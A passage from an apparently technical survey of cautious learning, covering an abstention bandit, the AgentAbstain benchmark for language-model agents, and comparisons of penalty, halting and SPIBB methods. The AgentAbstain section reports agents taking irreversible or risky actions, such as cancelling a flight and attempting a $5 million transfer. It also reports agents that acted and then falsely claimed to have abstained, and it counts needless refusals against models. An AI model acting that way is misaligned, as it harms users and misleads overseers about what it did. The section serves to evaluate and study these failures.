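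In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) remove the mentor and simplify the problem to a bandit, in which actions do not affect later situations. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input drawn independently from a fixed distribution and either commits, which means running a policy it learned earlier, or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative.

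Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, and the origin represents the most familiar situation, where committing is worthwhile. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than it would by choosing the better of committing and abstaining in every round. The agent sees a noisy reward when it commits but learns nothing when it abstains, whereas a KWIK learner always receives an observation after answering ⊥.

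Liaw and Plaut prove two impossibility results. One is that an agent that always commits in the first round, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms do this when they begin by trying every action once. Suppose the input is 2 units from the origin with probability ½, 4 units with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, and committing gives a reward of 1 minus L times the distance. Each possible distance adds L to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many distances, so the expected loss is infinite. The result requires inputs whose average distance is infinite. If the average is finite, the expected loss from the first commitment is finite too, though it may still be disastrous.

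In the other result, every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds. The reward for committing is either 1 everywhere or 1 minus L times the distance, and the agent can find out which only by committing. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, a single commitment loses 999 in the bad case, and never committing forgoes 1,000 in the good case. If both cases are equally likely, the expected regret is at least about 500. It grows in proportion to T whatever the agent does, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when every input is unfamiliar.

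Between these extremes, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the origin and cover it with cubes of side w = T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If the input lies outside these cubes, abstain.
3. If it lies inside one, take the average reward from earlier commitments in that cube. Add a margin for chance error, which shrinks as commitments accumulate, and a margin of L√n · w for variation within the cube. If the total is below zero, abstain.
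4. Otherwise commit, and update the cube's average.

Within the ball, the rule is as optimistic as R-max, because the agent keeps committing until the data show that a cube is harmful. The rule is cautious in that it limits the size of each mistake. With L = 1 and a million rounds, one bad commitment loses at most about 14.

The expected regret is

O( (L + s²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr(distance ≥ ln T) )

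where s measures the noise in the rewards. The last term covers rounds where the input is too far away to risk, each of which forgoes at most 1. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the whole expression grows more slowly than T.

An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, since the reward for committing is never more than 1. With one dimension and every constant set to 1, the first term of the algorithm's regret bound drops below T only after about 25 million rounds, and with two dimensions only after about 10²⁰. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't show that cautious learning beats never acting for runs of realistic length.

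The premise that abstaining always has a payoff of 0 suits the parked robot. It could also suit the shop, if abstaining means placing the usual order and the owner measures payoffs relative to what that order would have earned. It doesn't suit the car, because the loss from braking in a motorway lane depends on the traffic, and braking changes the next situation. The algorithm would count that loss as 0. It also needs to know L and the noise level. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge a further limit, that no loss in their model is permanently irreparable. A loss of any given size becomes tolerable if T is large enough, so the model has no equivalent of a state the agent can't escape.

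### Whether language-model agents withhold critical actions

Many systems now in use have no separate detector. In a language-model agent, the model decides which tools to call, such as those that send an email or make a payment, and whether it stops depends largely on its own judgement. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement in 17 models across 42 simulated environments.

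The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent can properly complete one task in each pair. The other differs in a single detail that makes completing it wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. A model passes a pair only if it gets both right, so needless refusals count against it. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act has an expected score of at most 25%. If a task involves changing something, a program checks whether the agent made the critical tool call, and a language model judges the final reply. About half of the pairs involve only requests for information, and the language model alone judges these.

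The eight scenarios differ in what goes wrong and when the agent can notice it. The last column is the average of the 17 models' scores.

| Scenario | When the agent can notice | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | Before acting | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | Before acting | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | Before acting | 33% |
| High stakes | Before acting | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | Before acting | 67% |
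| Tool failure | While working | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | While working | 28% |
| Emergent risk | While working | 55% |

Models noticed missing or broken tools far more reliably than they noticed conflicting evidence, such as a document whose own data gave its version as 2024 when the official register gave 2025.

The next table gives the scores by model. The last column shows how often the model abstained on the altered task, counting only pairs where it completed the proper one.

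| Model | Pairs passed | Abstained, given that it could do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 59.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9% | 49.6% |
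| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Each model tried each task once, and the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so small differences in rank mean little. The models also date from spring 2026 or earlier.

On average, the models completed 81% of the proper tasks but abstained on only 59% of the altered ones. Models that were good at the tasks were not necessarily good at abstaining. Gemini 3 Flash completed 92% and abstained on 44%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that abstained correctly more often than it completed tasks. The models refused about as often when an action would change something (63%) as when the task was a request for information (62%).

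The agent can refuse at the start of every task without penalty, so the benchmark mostly tests the detector. In scenarios where the problem appears during the task, 74% of failures came when the model continued after a tool had returned the warning sign. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

A refusal can also come too late. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight, which could not be undone, before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took the critical action or delivered the answer and then claimed to have abstained. In *Agentic Abstention*, Luo, Wen and Wang distinguish agents that stop as soon as a task is clearly impossible from those that first take further pointless steps. They argue that an agent needs a stopping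 policy as well as a policy for the task.

The 59.5% score on AgentAbstain describes one model's behaviour on these 263 pairs, in environments that only the agent changes. It does not guarantee any limit on how often the same model would wrongly take an irreversible action in a live system, or on how much damage that action would do.

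## Penalty, halt and baseline compared on the same problems

The theorems for penalties, halting and SPIBB rest on different assumptions, so their bounds alone don't settle which method does best on a given problem. The methods give different results on two small decision problems that can be worked out by hand. The action with few records is bad in the first problem, while the actions with few records are the good ones in the second.

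### One tempting action with two records

A planner has to choose once among three actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 1.

| Action | Records | Estimated reward | True mean reward | Baseline probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| B | 80 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| C | 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.02 |

The baseline earns 0.488 on average. It takes action C 2% of the time, which should produce about 20 records of C out of 982. There are only two, so the example assumes that most of the records came from an earlier policy that avoided C. C looks best because both of its records show the highest reward. If C always gives a reward of either 1 or −1, the chance of two such records is 1 in 16. A planner without safeguards picks C and earns −0.5.

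A penalty of κ/√N subtracts 0.71κ from the estimate for C, 0.11κ from B's and 0.03κ from A's. The planner still picks C if κ is below about 0.67. It picks B, the best action, if κ is between about 0.67 and 1.27, and A if κ is higher. Hoeffding's inequality gives a κ of 2.9 if the user wants 95% confidence that no estimate exceeds the true value by more than its penalty. The planner then picks A and earns 0.5, slightly more than the baseline.

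MOReL's halt state would not help here, because its penalty starts one step after the unknown pair and this problem has only one step. R-MIN immediately gives an unknown pair the lowest possible value. With a threshold of 10 records, C counts as unknown and gets −1, so the planner picks B and earns 0.6.

SPIBB with the same threshold leaves C at its 2% and moves the other 98% to B, which earns

0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × (−0.5) = 0.578

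It earns 0.022 less than halting because it keeps taking a bad action that the baseline took.

How good a penalty looks also depends on the measure used. Across many datasets like this one, each with two records of C and accurate estimates for A and B, the planner with κ = 0.3 picks C in one dataset out of 16 and B in the rest. Its average is 0.531, well above the baseline, but its worst results are all −0.5. Researchers therefore also report the 1%-CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average over the worst 1% of runs. This is −0.5 for the penalty with κ = 0.3 and 0.578 for SPIBB, the same as SPIBB's mean.

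### Fifty good actions with few records each

In the second problem, the baseline has made 1,000 choices among 51 actions. It spreads 90% of them evenly over 50 actions worth 0.9 each, so each has 18 records. The remaining 10% go to a single action worth 0.2, which has 100 records. All the estimates happen to be right, and the baseline earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

With a threshold of 30, halting treats all 50 good actions as unknown and gives them −1. The planner therefore replaces a good policy with the last action, which is the worst available and earns 0.2.

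SPIBB has only one well-observed action here, so no probability moves and the policy still earns 0.83.

A penalty does better than either. It lowers the value of a good action to 0.9 − 0.24κ and that of the poor one to 0.2 − 0.10κ, so the planner still chooses a good action and earns 0.9 if κ is below about 5.2. For 51 actions, Hoeffding's inequality requires a κ of only 3.7. With a penalty, the choice depends on both the size of an action's apparent advantage and the number of records behind it, whereas a threshold depends only on the number of records.

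The table puts the two problems side by side, with a threshold of 30 in both. (In the first problem this gives the same results as a threshold of 10.)

| Method | Reward in the first problem | Reward in the second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.488 | 0.83 |
| No safeguards | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Penalty, κ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Penalty, κ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Penalty, κ = 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Penalty, κ = 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
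| Halting | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| SPIBB | 0.578 | 0.83 |

A penalty with κ = 1 is the best choice in both problems, but nobody could tell that from the records alone. The results also depend on the thresholds. At a threshold of 10, every action in the second problem would count as known, and halting and SPIBB would both earn 0.9.

Penalties also benefit from the problem having a single step, because a provable penalty has to be much larger over a long horizon. Even with one step, penalties can fail the way halting does. Suppose the baseline spreads the same 900 choices over 100 good actions, with nine records each. The provable κ is then 3.9, which lowers a good action's value to −0.40 and the poor one's only to −0.19. The planner therefore picks the poor action, while SPIBB still earns 0.83.

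### Why halting can fall below the baseline

As before, J is a policy's true value and J_p its score in the pessimistic MDP. Let Δ be MOReL's allowance for errors at known pairs and in the first state. Kidambi and colleagues compare the chosen policy π̂ with the optimal one, but the same steps work with the baseline π_b:

1. The true value of π̂ is at least its score minus the allowance, so J(π̂) ≥ J_p(π̂) − Δ.
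2. The planner chose π̂ for its score, so J_p(π̂) ≥ J_p(π_b) − ε_π, where ε_π is the planner's own shortfall.
3. The baseline's score may be too low, so J_p(π_b) ≥ J(π_b) − Δ − (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · E[γ^T], where T is the number of steps before the baseline first takes an unknown pair.

Putting these together gives

J(π_b) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_π + 2Δ + (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · E[γ^T]

The last term depends only on the baseline's behavior. If the baseline soon reaches an unknown state-action pair, the pessimistic MDP undervalues the baseline, and a worse policy that stays among known pairs can score higher.

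The term is large when the planner faces the second problem repeatedly with γ = 0.95. The problem has only one state, so the model's transitions are perfect and Δ is zero. The baseline takes an unknown action 90% of the time, which makes E[γ^T] 0.994. The bound on the shortfall is therefore 39.8, when no two policies can differ by more than 40. The actual shortfall is 12.6, because MOReL chooses the poor action, which it scores at 4, over a good action, which it scores at −18.1 because HALT follows it.

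The actual loss can come much closer to the bound, so no better proof could remove the term. Suppose the baseline has made 10,000 choices, 0.1% of them for each of 990 actions with a reward of 1 and the remaining 1% for an action with a reward of −0.89. With a threshold of 30, only the last action is known. Taking it forever scores −17.8, while any of the others scores −18, so MOReL takes the bad action forever. The baseline scores 19.6, so the new policy falls short by 37.4.

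SPIBB's bound has no such term because the baseline is one of the policies that SPIBB may choose, and the others all take the rarely seen actions as often as the baseline does. In the first problem, SPIBB's gain over the baseline is 0.09 whatever C is really worth, because C contributes the same amount to both. Halting's gain is 0.112 if C is worth −0.5 but only 0.082 if C is worth 1.

SPIBB's bound is still far too loose at low thresholds, but its error term shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, no matter how many of the baseline's actions remain unknown.

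Enough data from the baseline removes the extra term from MOReL's bound as well. With 2,000 records in the second problem, each good action would have 36. All of them would be known at a threshold of 30, and the planner would pick one. Kidambi and colleagues prove the general version for n independent trajectories from the baseline, provided that

n ≥ (C / d_min²) · ln( 1 / (δ d_min) )

Here d_min is the smallest share of discounted time that the baseline spends on any pair it takes, and C is a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. The proof sets the tolerance α loosely enough that every pair the baseline takes counts as known. With high probability, T is then infinite and the term that depends on it disappears, leaving an error that shrinks as n grows.

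This condition is hard to meet if the baseline rarely visits some pairs. In the repeated second problem, d_min is 0.018, so with C = 1 and δ = 0.05 the formula requires about 21,600 trajectories. If the baseline spends only 1 part in 100,000 of its time on some pair, the formula requires 145 billion. The user also has to know d_min, which depends on the real system. Loosening α without enough data doesn't help, since it only moves the loss from the halting term into Δ.

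The program that Kidambi and colleagues tested probably avoids most of this problem in practice, because it sets its detector's threshold from the disagreement on the recorded pairs. If the baseline made the recordings, most of what it does should count as known, whether or not the model predicts it correctly.

MOReL scored well above the policy that made the recordings, though that policy was only partly trained and so fairly easy to beat. The recording policy earned roughly 1,000 for the hopper, the walker and the four-legged robot, and 4,000 for the cheetah. MOReL reached about 3,600 to 3,700 for the first three and 6,000 for the cheetah. These are averages over five training runs, which is too few to estimate how bad the worst 1% would be.

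Halting did not win everywhere, though. On the cheetah datasets in D4RL, MOPO's penalty beat it by as much as 13 points.

### A small grid, 100,000 times

Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with penalties on a grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the direction it chose 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6.

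In each of 100,000 runs, the baseline generated between 10 and 10,000 trajectories, a policy was trained with each method, and each policy was evaluated in the true environment. The 1%-CVaR is therefore an average over the 1,000 worst runs.

The planner with no added safeguards beat the baseline on average, but more data did not always improve it, and its worst runs were poor even with large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contains only one or two records of them, and the planner relied on those records. It gave the worst possible value to any state-action pair that never occurred in the data, so it was in effect R-MIN with a threshold of one record. When the researchers gave these unseen pairs the best possible value instead, the results were very poor.

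RaMDP, the count-based penalty, tied for the best average performance with Π≤b-SPIBB, the variant that may lower a rare action's probability but never raise it. Ordinary SPIBB did nearly as well. But RaMDP performed this well only with κ close to 0.003. At 0.002 and below, it behaved like the planner without safeguards, and at 0.004 and above, it avoided the goal altogether because the squares near the goal had fewer records than those in the middle of the grid. Laroche and colleagues calculate that the theory behind RaMDP requires a κ of about 100, more than 30,000 times the value that worked.

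Planning for the worst model that fits the data failed in the same way. It produced policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, instead of moving toward the goal. They performed so badly that their worst 1% did not fit on the graph.

Even at κ = 0.003, RaMDP had some catastrophic runs on small datasets that did not show in its average. The worst 1% of Π≤b-SPIBB runs stayed above the baseline. Ordinary SPIBB fell slightly below the baseline with 10 trajectories and a low threshold, but it was safe with a threshold of 20 and still came close to the best possible score on large datasets.

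The comparison is somewhat unfair to RaMDP and to worst-case planning. Both originally include a final test that returns the baseline unless the new policy is certain to be better. The new policies failed this test every time, so Laroche and colleagues reported results without it. With the test, both methods would always have returned the baseline, which is perfectly safe but never an improvement.

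The comparison also included the t-test version of Thomas and colleagues' importance-sampling test, which was nearly safe but improved less than SPIBB did. Its confidence level was only 10%, the setting that gave the best compromise between safety and improvement on this grid.

### Records from a different policy

SPIBB's theorem requires data collected by the baseline policy. To see how much this matters, Laroche and colleagues kept the same grid and baseline but collected the data with a policy that moves at random.

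Both versions of SPIBB still clearly beat the other methods in the worst 1% of runs, but they were no longer completely safe with 20 trajectories or fewer and a threshold of 10 or less. The planner without safeguards improved steadily with more data and was safe with 100 or more trajectories. RaMDP did no better than that planner. Random moves cover all the actions evenly, so the data contain fewer pairs with only one or two misleading records.

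Π≤b-SPIBB lost its lead over ordinary SPIBB, because in random data a low count reveals nothing about how good the action is.

### Weak and strong baselines

Laroche and colleagues generated a new random problem for each run, because a single grid might happen to suit one method. The problems have 50 states according to the main text and 25 according to the appendix. Each state has four actions, each action can lead to four states, and only the state that is hardest to reach gives a reward.

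They also varied the quality of the baseline. A quality of 0.1 means the baseline's performance is a tenth of the way from that of a random policy to that of the optimal one, and 0.9 means it is nine tenths of the way. They scored each new policy so that 0 means as good as the baseline and 1 means optimal.

With the weak baseline, RaMDP and the planner without safeguards performed best, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets but caught up on larger ones. Copying a nearly random policy gives up a lot of performance for little protection, because a mistake can hardly do worse than that policy.

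With the strong baseline, Π≤b-SPIBB had the best average, followed by RaMDP, ordinary SPIBB and the planner without safeguards. Only the two SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1%. Across all the baselines, RaMDP was unsafe over a large part of the range, mainly where the baseline was strong or the dataset small, while Π≤b-SPIBB was safe throughout.

A new policy with an unsafe score can still be good. If the baseline is 90% of the way to optimal, a policy that scores −0.5 is 85% of the way there. That might be enough for someone who only needs a good policy, but perhaps not for someone replacing a working system.

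Nadjahi and colleagues ran a similar test with a strong baseline and found a different order on average, with RaMDP and the planner without safeguards first. Both were again unsafe in the worst 1%. The order probably changed because the researchers added a second, easier-to-reach goal after creating each baseline, which left the baseline further from optimal and gave bolder methods more to gain.

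In the worst 0.1% of runs, their soft version of SPIBB, which allows small changes to uncertain actions, fell slightly below the baseline only at quality 0.9 with fewer than 20 trajectories. RaMDP was as sensitive to tuning as it had been on the grid. With κ at 0.0035 or higher, its policy no longer aimed for the goal.

### The helicopter task

For continuous states, Laroche and colleagues used a simulated helicopter that must leave a square area as close as possible to one corner. The state is its position and velocity, and the actions are nine combinations of thrust. The reward comes only at the end and ranges from −1, for flying too fast or leaving far from the corner, to 10. The baseline was a partly trained neural network with some randomness added.

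The experiment used 20 datasets of each size and 15 training runs on each, for 300 runs per setting, and scores were averaged over all runs and over the worst 10%. Ordinary DQN, the neural network method without safeguards, was much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average at thresholds of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

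RaMDP, the penalty that did well on the grid, failed here. Laroche and colleagues tried eight values of κ between 0.001 and 0.1, with 75 runs each. RaMDP improved a little on DQN but stayed far below the baseline. When Nadjahi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 records, SPIBB-DQN and its soft version both beat RaMDP by a wide margin. With each SPIBB method at its best setting, the worst 10% of runs scored higher than the baseline's average.

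Part of the risk on this task comes from training. Laroche and colleagues trained DQN repeatedly on a single dataset and got very different policies depending on the random starting weights. SPIBB-DQN gave stable results at thresholds of 4 and above. Copying the baseline for some actions leaves fewer choices that training can get wrong.

SPIBB's advantage also depended on the amount of noise in the helicopter's movements. With less noise, the baseline flew better and was harder to improve on. SPIBB-DQN still outperformed the baseline when there was too much noise for any policy to aim the helicopter properly.

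The penalty in these results is based on approximate counts, whereas MOPO and MOReL detect uncertainty with an ensemble of models. None of these papers compares SPIBB with MOPO or MOReL, so the helicopter results don't show how either would perform against SPIBB.

### Lowering values or restricting policies

Scholl and colleagues divide the methods into two classes. The first class, which includes RaMDP, DUIPI and R-MIN, lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions and then lets the planner choose freely. Halting is therefore in the same class as penalties. The second class, which includes SPIBB and its soft versions, leaves the values unchanged and restricts which policies the planner may choose.

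The planner picks the action with the highest value, however low that value is. In the second worked problem, this was a bad action that was well recorded in the data. By contrast, a restriction on policies holds whatever the values are.

The comparison of the classes uses two benchmarks, with 10,000 runs on each. One uses random problems with 50 states and a strong baseline, again with an easier goal added afterwards. The other is the boat near the waterfall, where the stream is stronger on one side of the river and the turbulence is stronger on the other. The baseline for the boat steers for the middle of the river and acts at random 10% of the time. It scores 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a random policy and 43.1 for the best policy.

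The methods that lower values generally had the best average performance on both benchmarks, especially with plenty of data, and RaMDP led on the boat. The methods that restrict policies generally did better in the worst 1% of runs. The planner without safeguards had a lower average than several of the cautious methods, so caution need not reduce average performance. That planner's worst runs on the boat were too bad to show on the graph.

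The original SPIBB methods were the weakest of the restricting class. The strongest was a soft version called Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which limits how much the planner may increase an uncertain action's probability but not how much it may decrease it. This version has no proof of safety. The closely related Adv-Soft-SPIBB has one but performed slightly worse.

DUIPI, which subtracts a multiple of each value's estimated standard deviation, was an exception. With enough data, it did better than every restricting method in the worst 1% on the random problems. It did poorly on the boat problem in this comparison, and Scholl and colleagues suspect that it had trouble estimating the variance. But it had the best worst-case results on the same boat problem in their separate test of guarantees, which used a slightly different baseline and up to a million recorded steps. When data are plentiful,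 a penalty that closely tracks the uncertainty can be safer than a restriction that keeps the planner near the baseline.

The best count thresholds also carried over between problems better than the best κ for RaMDP. Scholl and colleagues used much the same thresholds on both benchmarks but raised κ from 0.05 on the random problems to 2 on the boat, a factor of 40. Rewards on the boat go up to 4 instead of 1, which explains only a factor of four. Their κ for the random problems is also more than ten times the value at which Nadjahi and colleagues found that RaMDP's policy no longer headed for the goal in very similar problems. Differences in implementation may be responsible.

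A count threshold doesn't depend on the units of reward, so a user has a reasonable chance of guessing a workable one. A penalty's weight has to match both the size of the rewards and the model's error. A user who has only past records can't tune that weight as the researchers did, by testing many values in the true environment.
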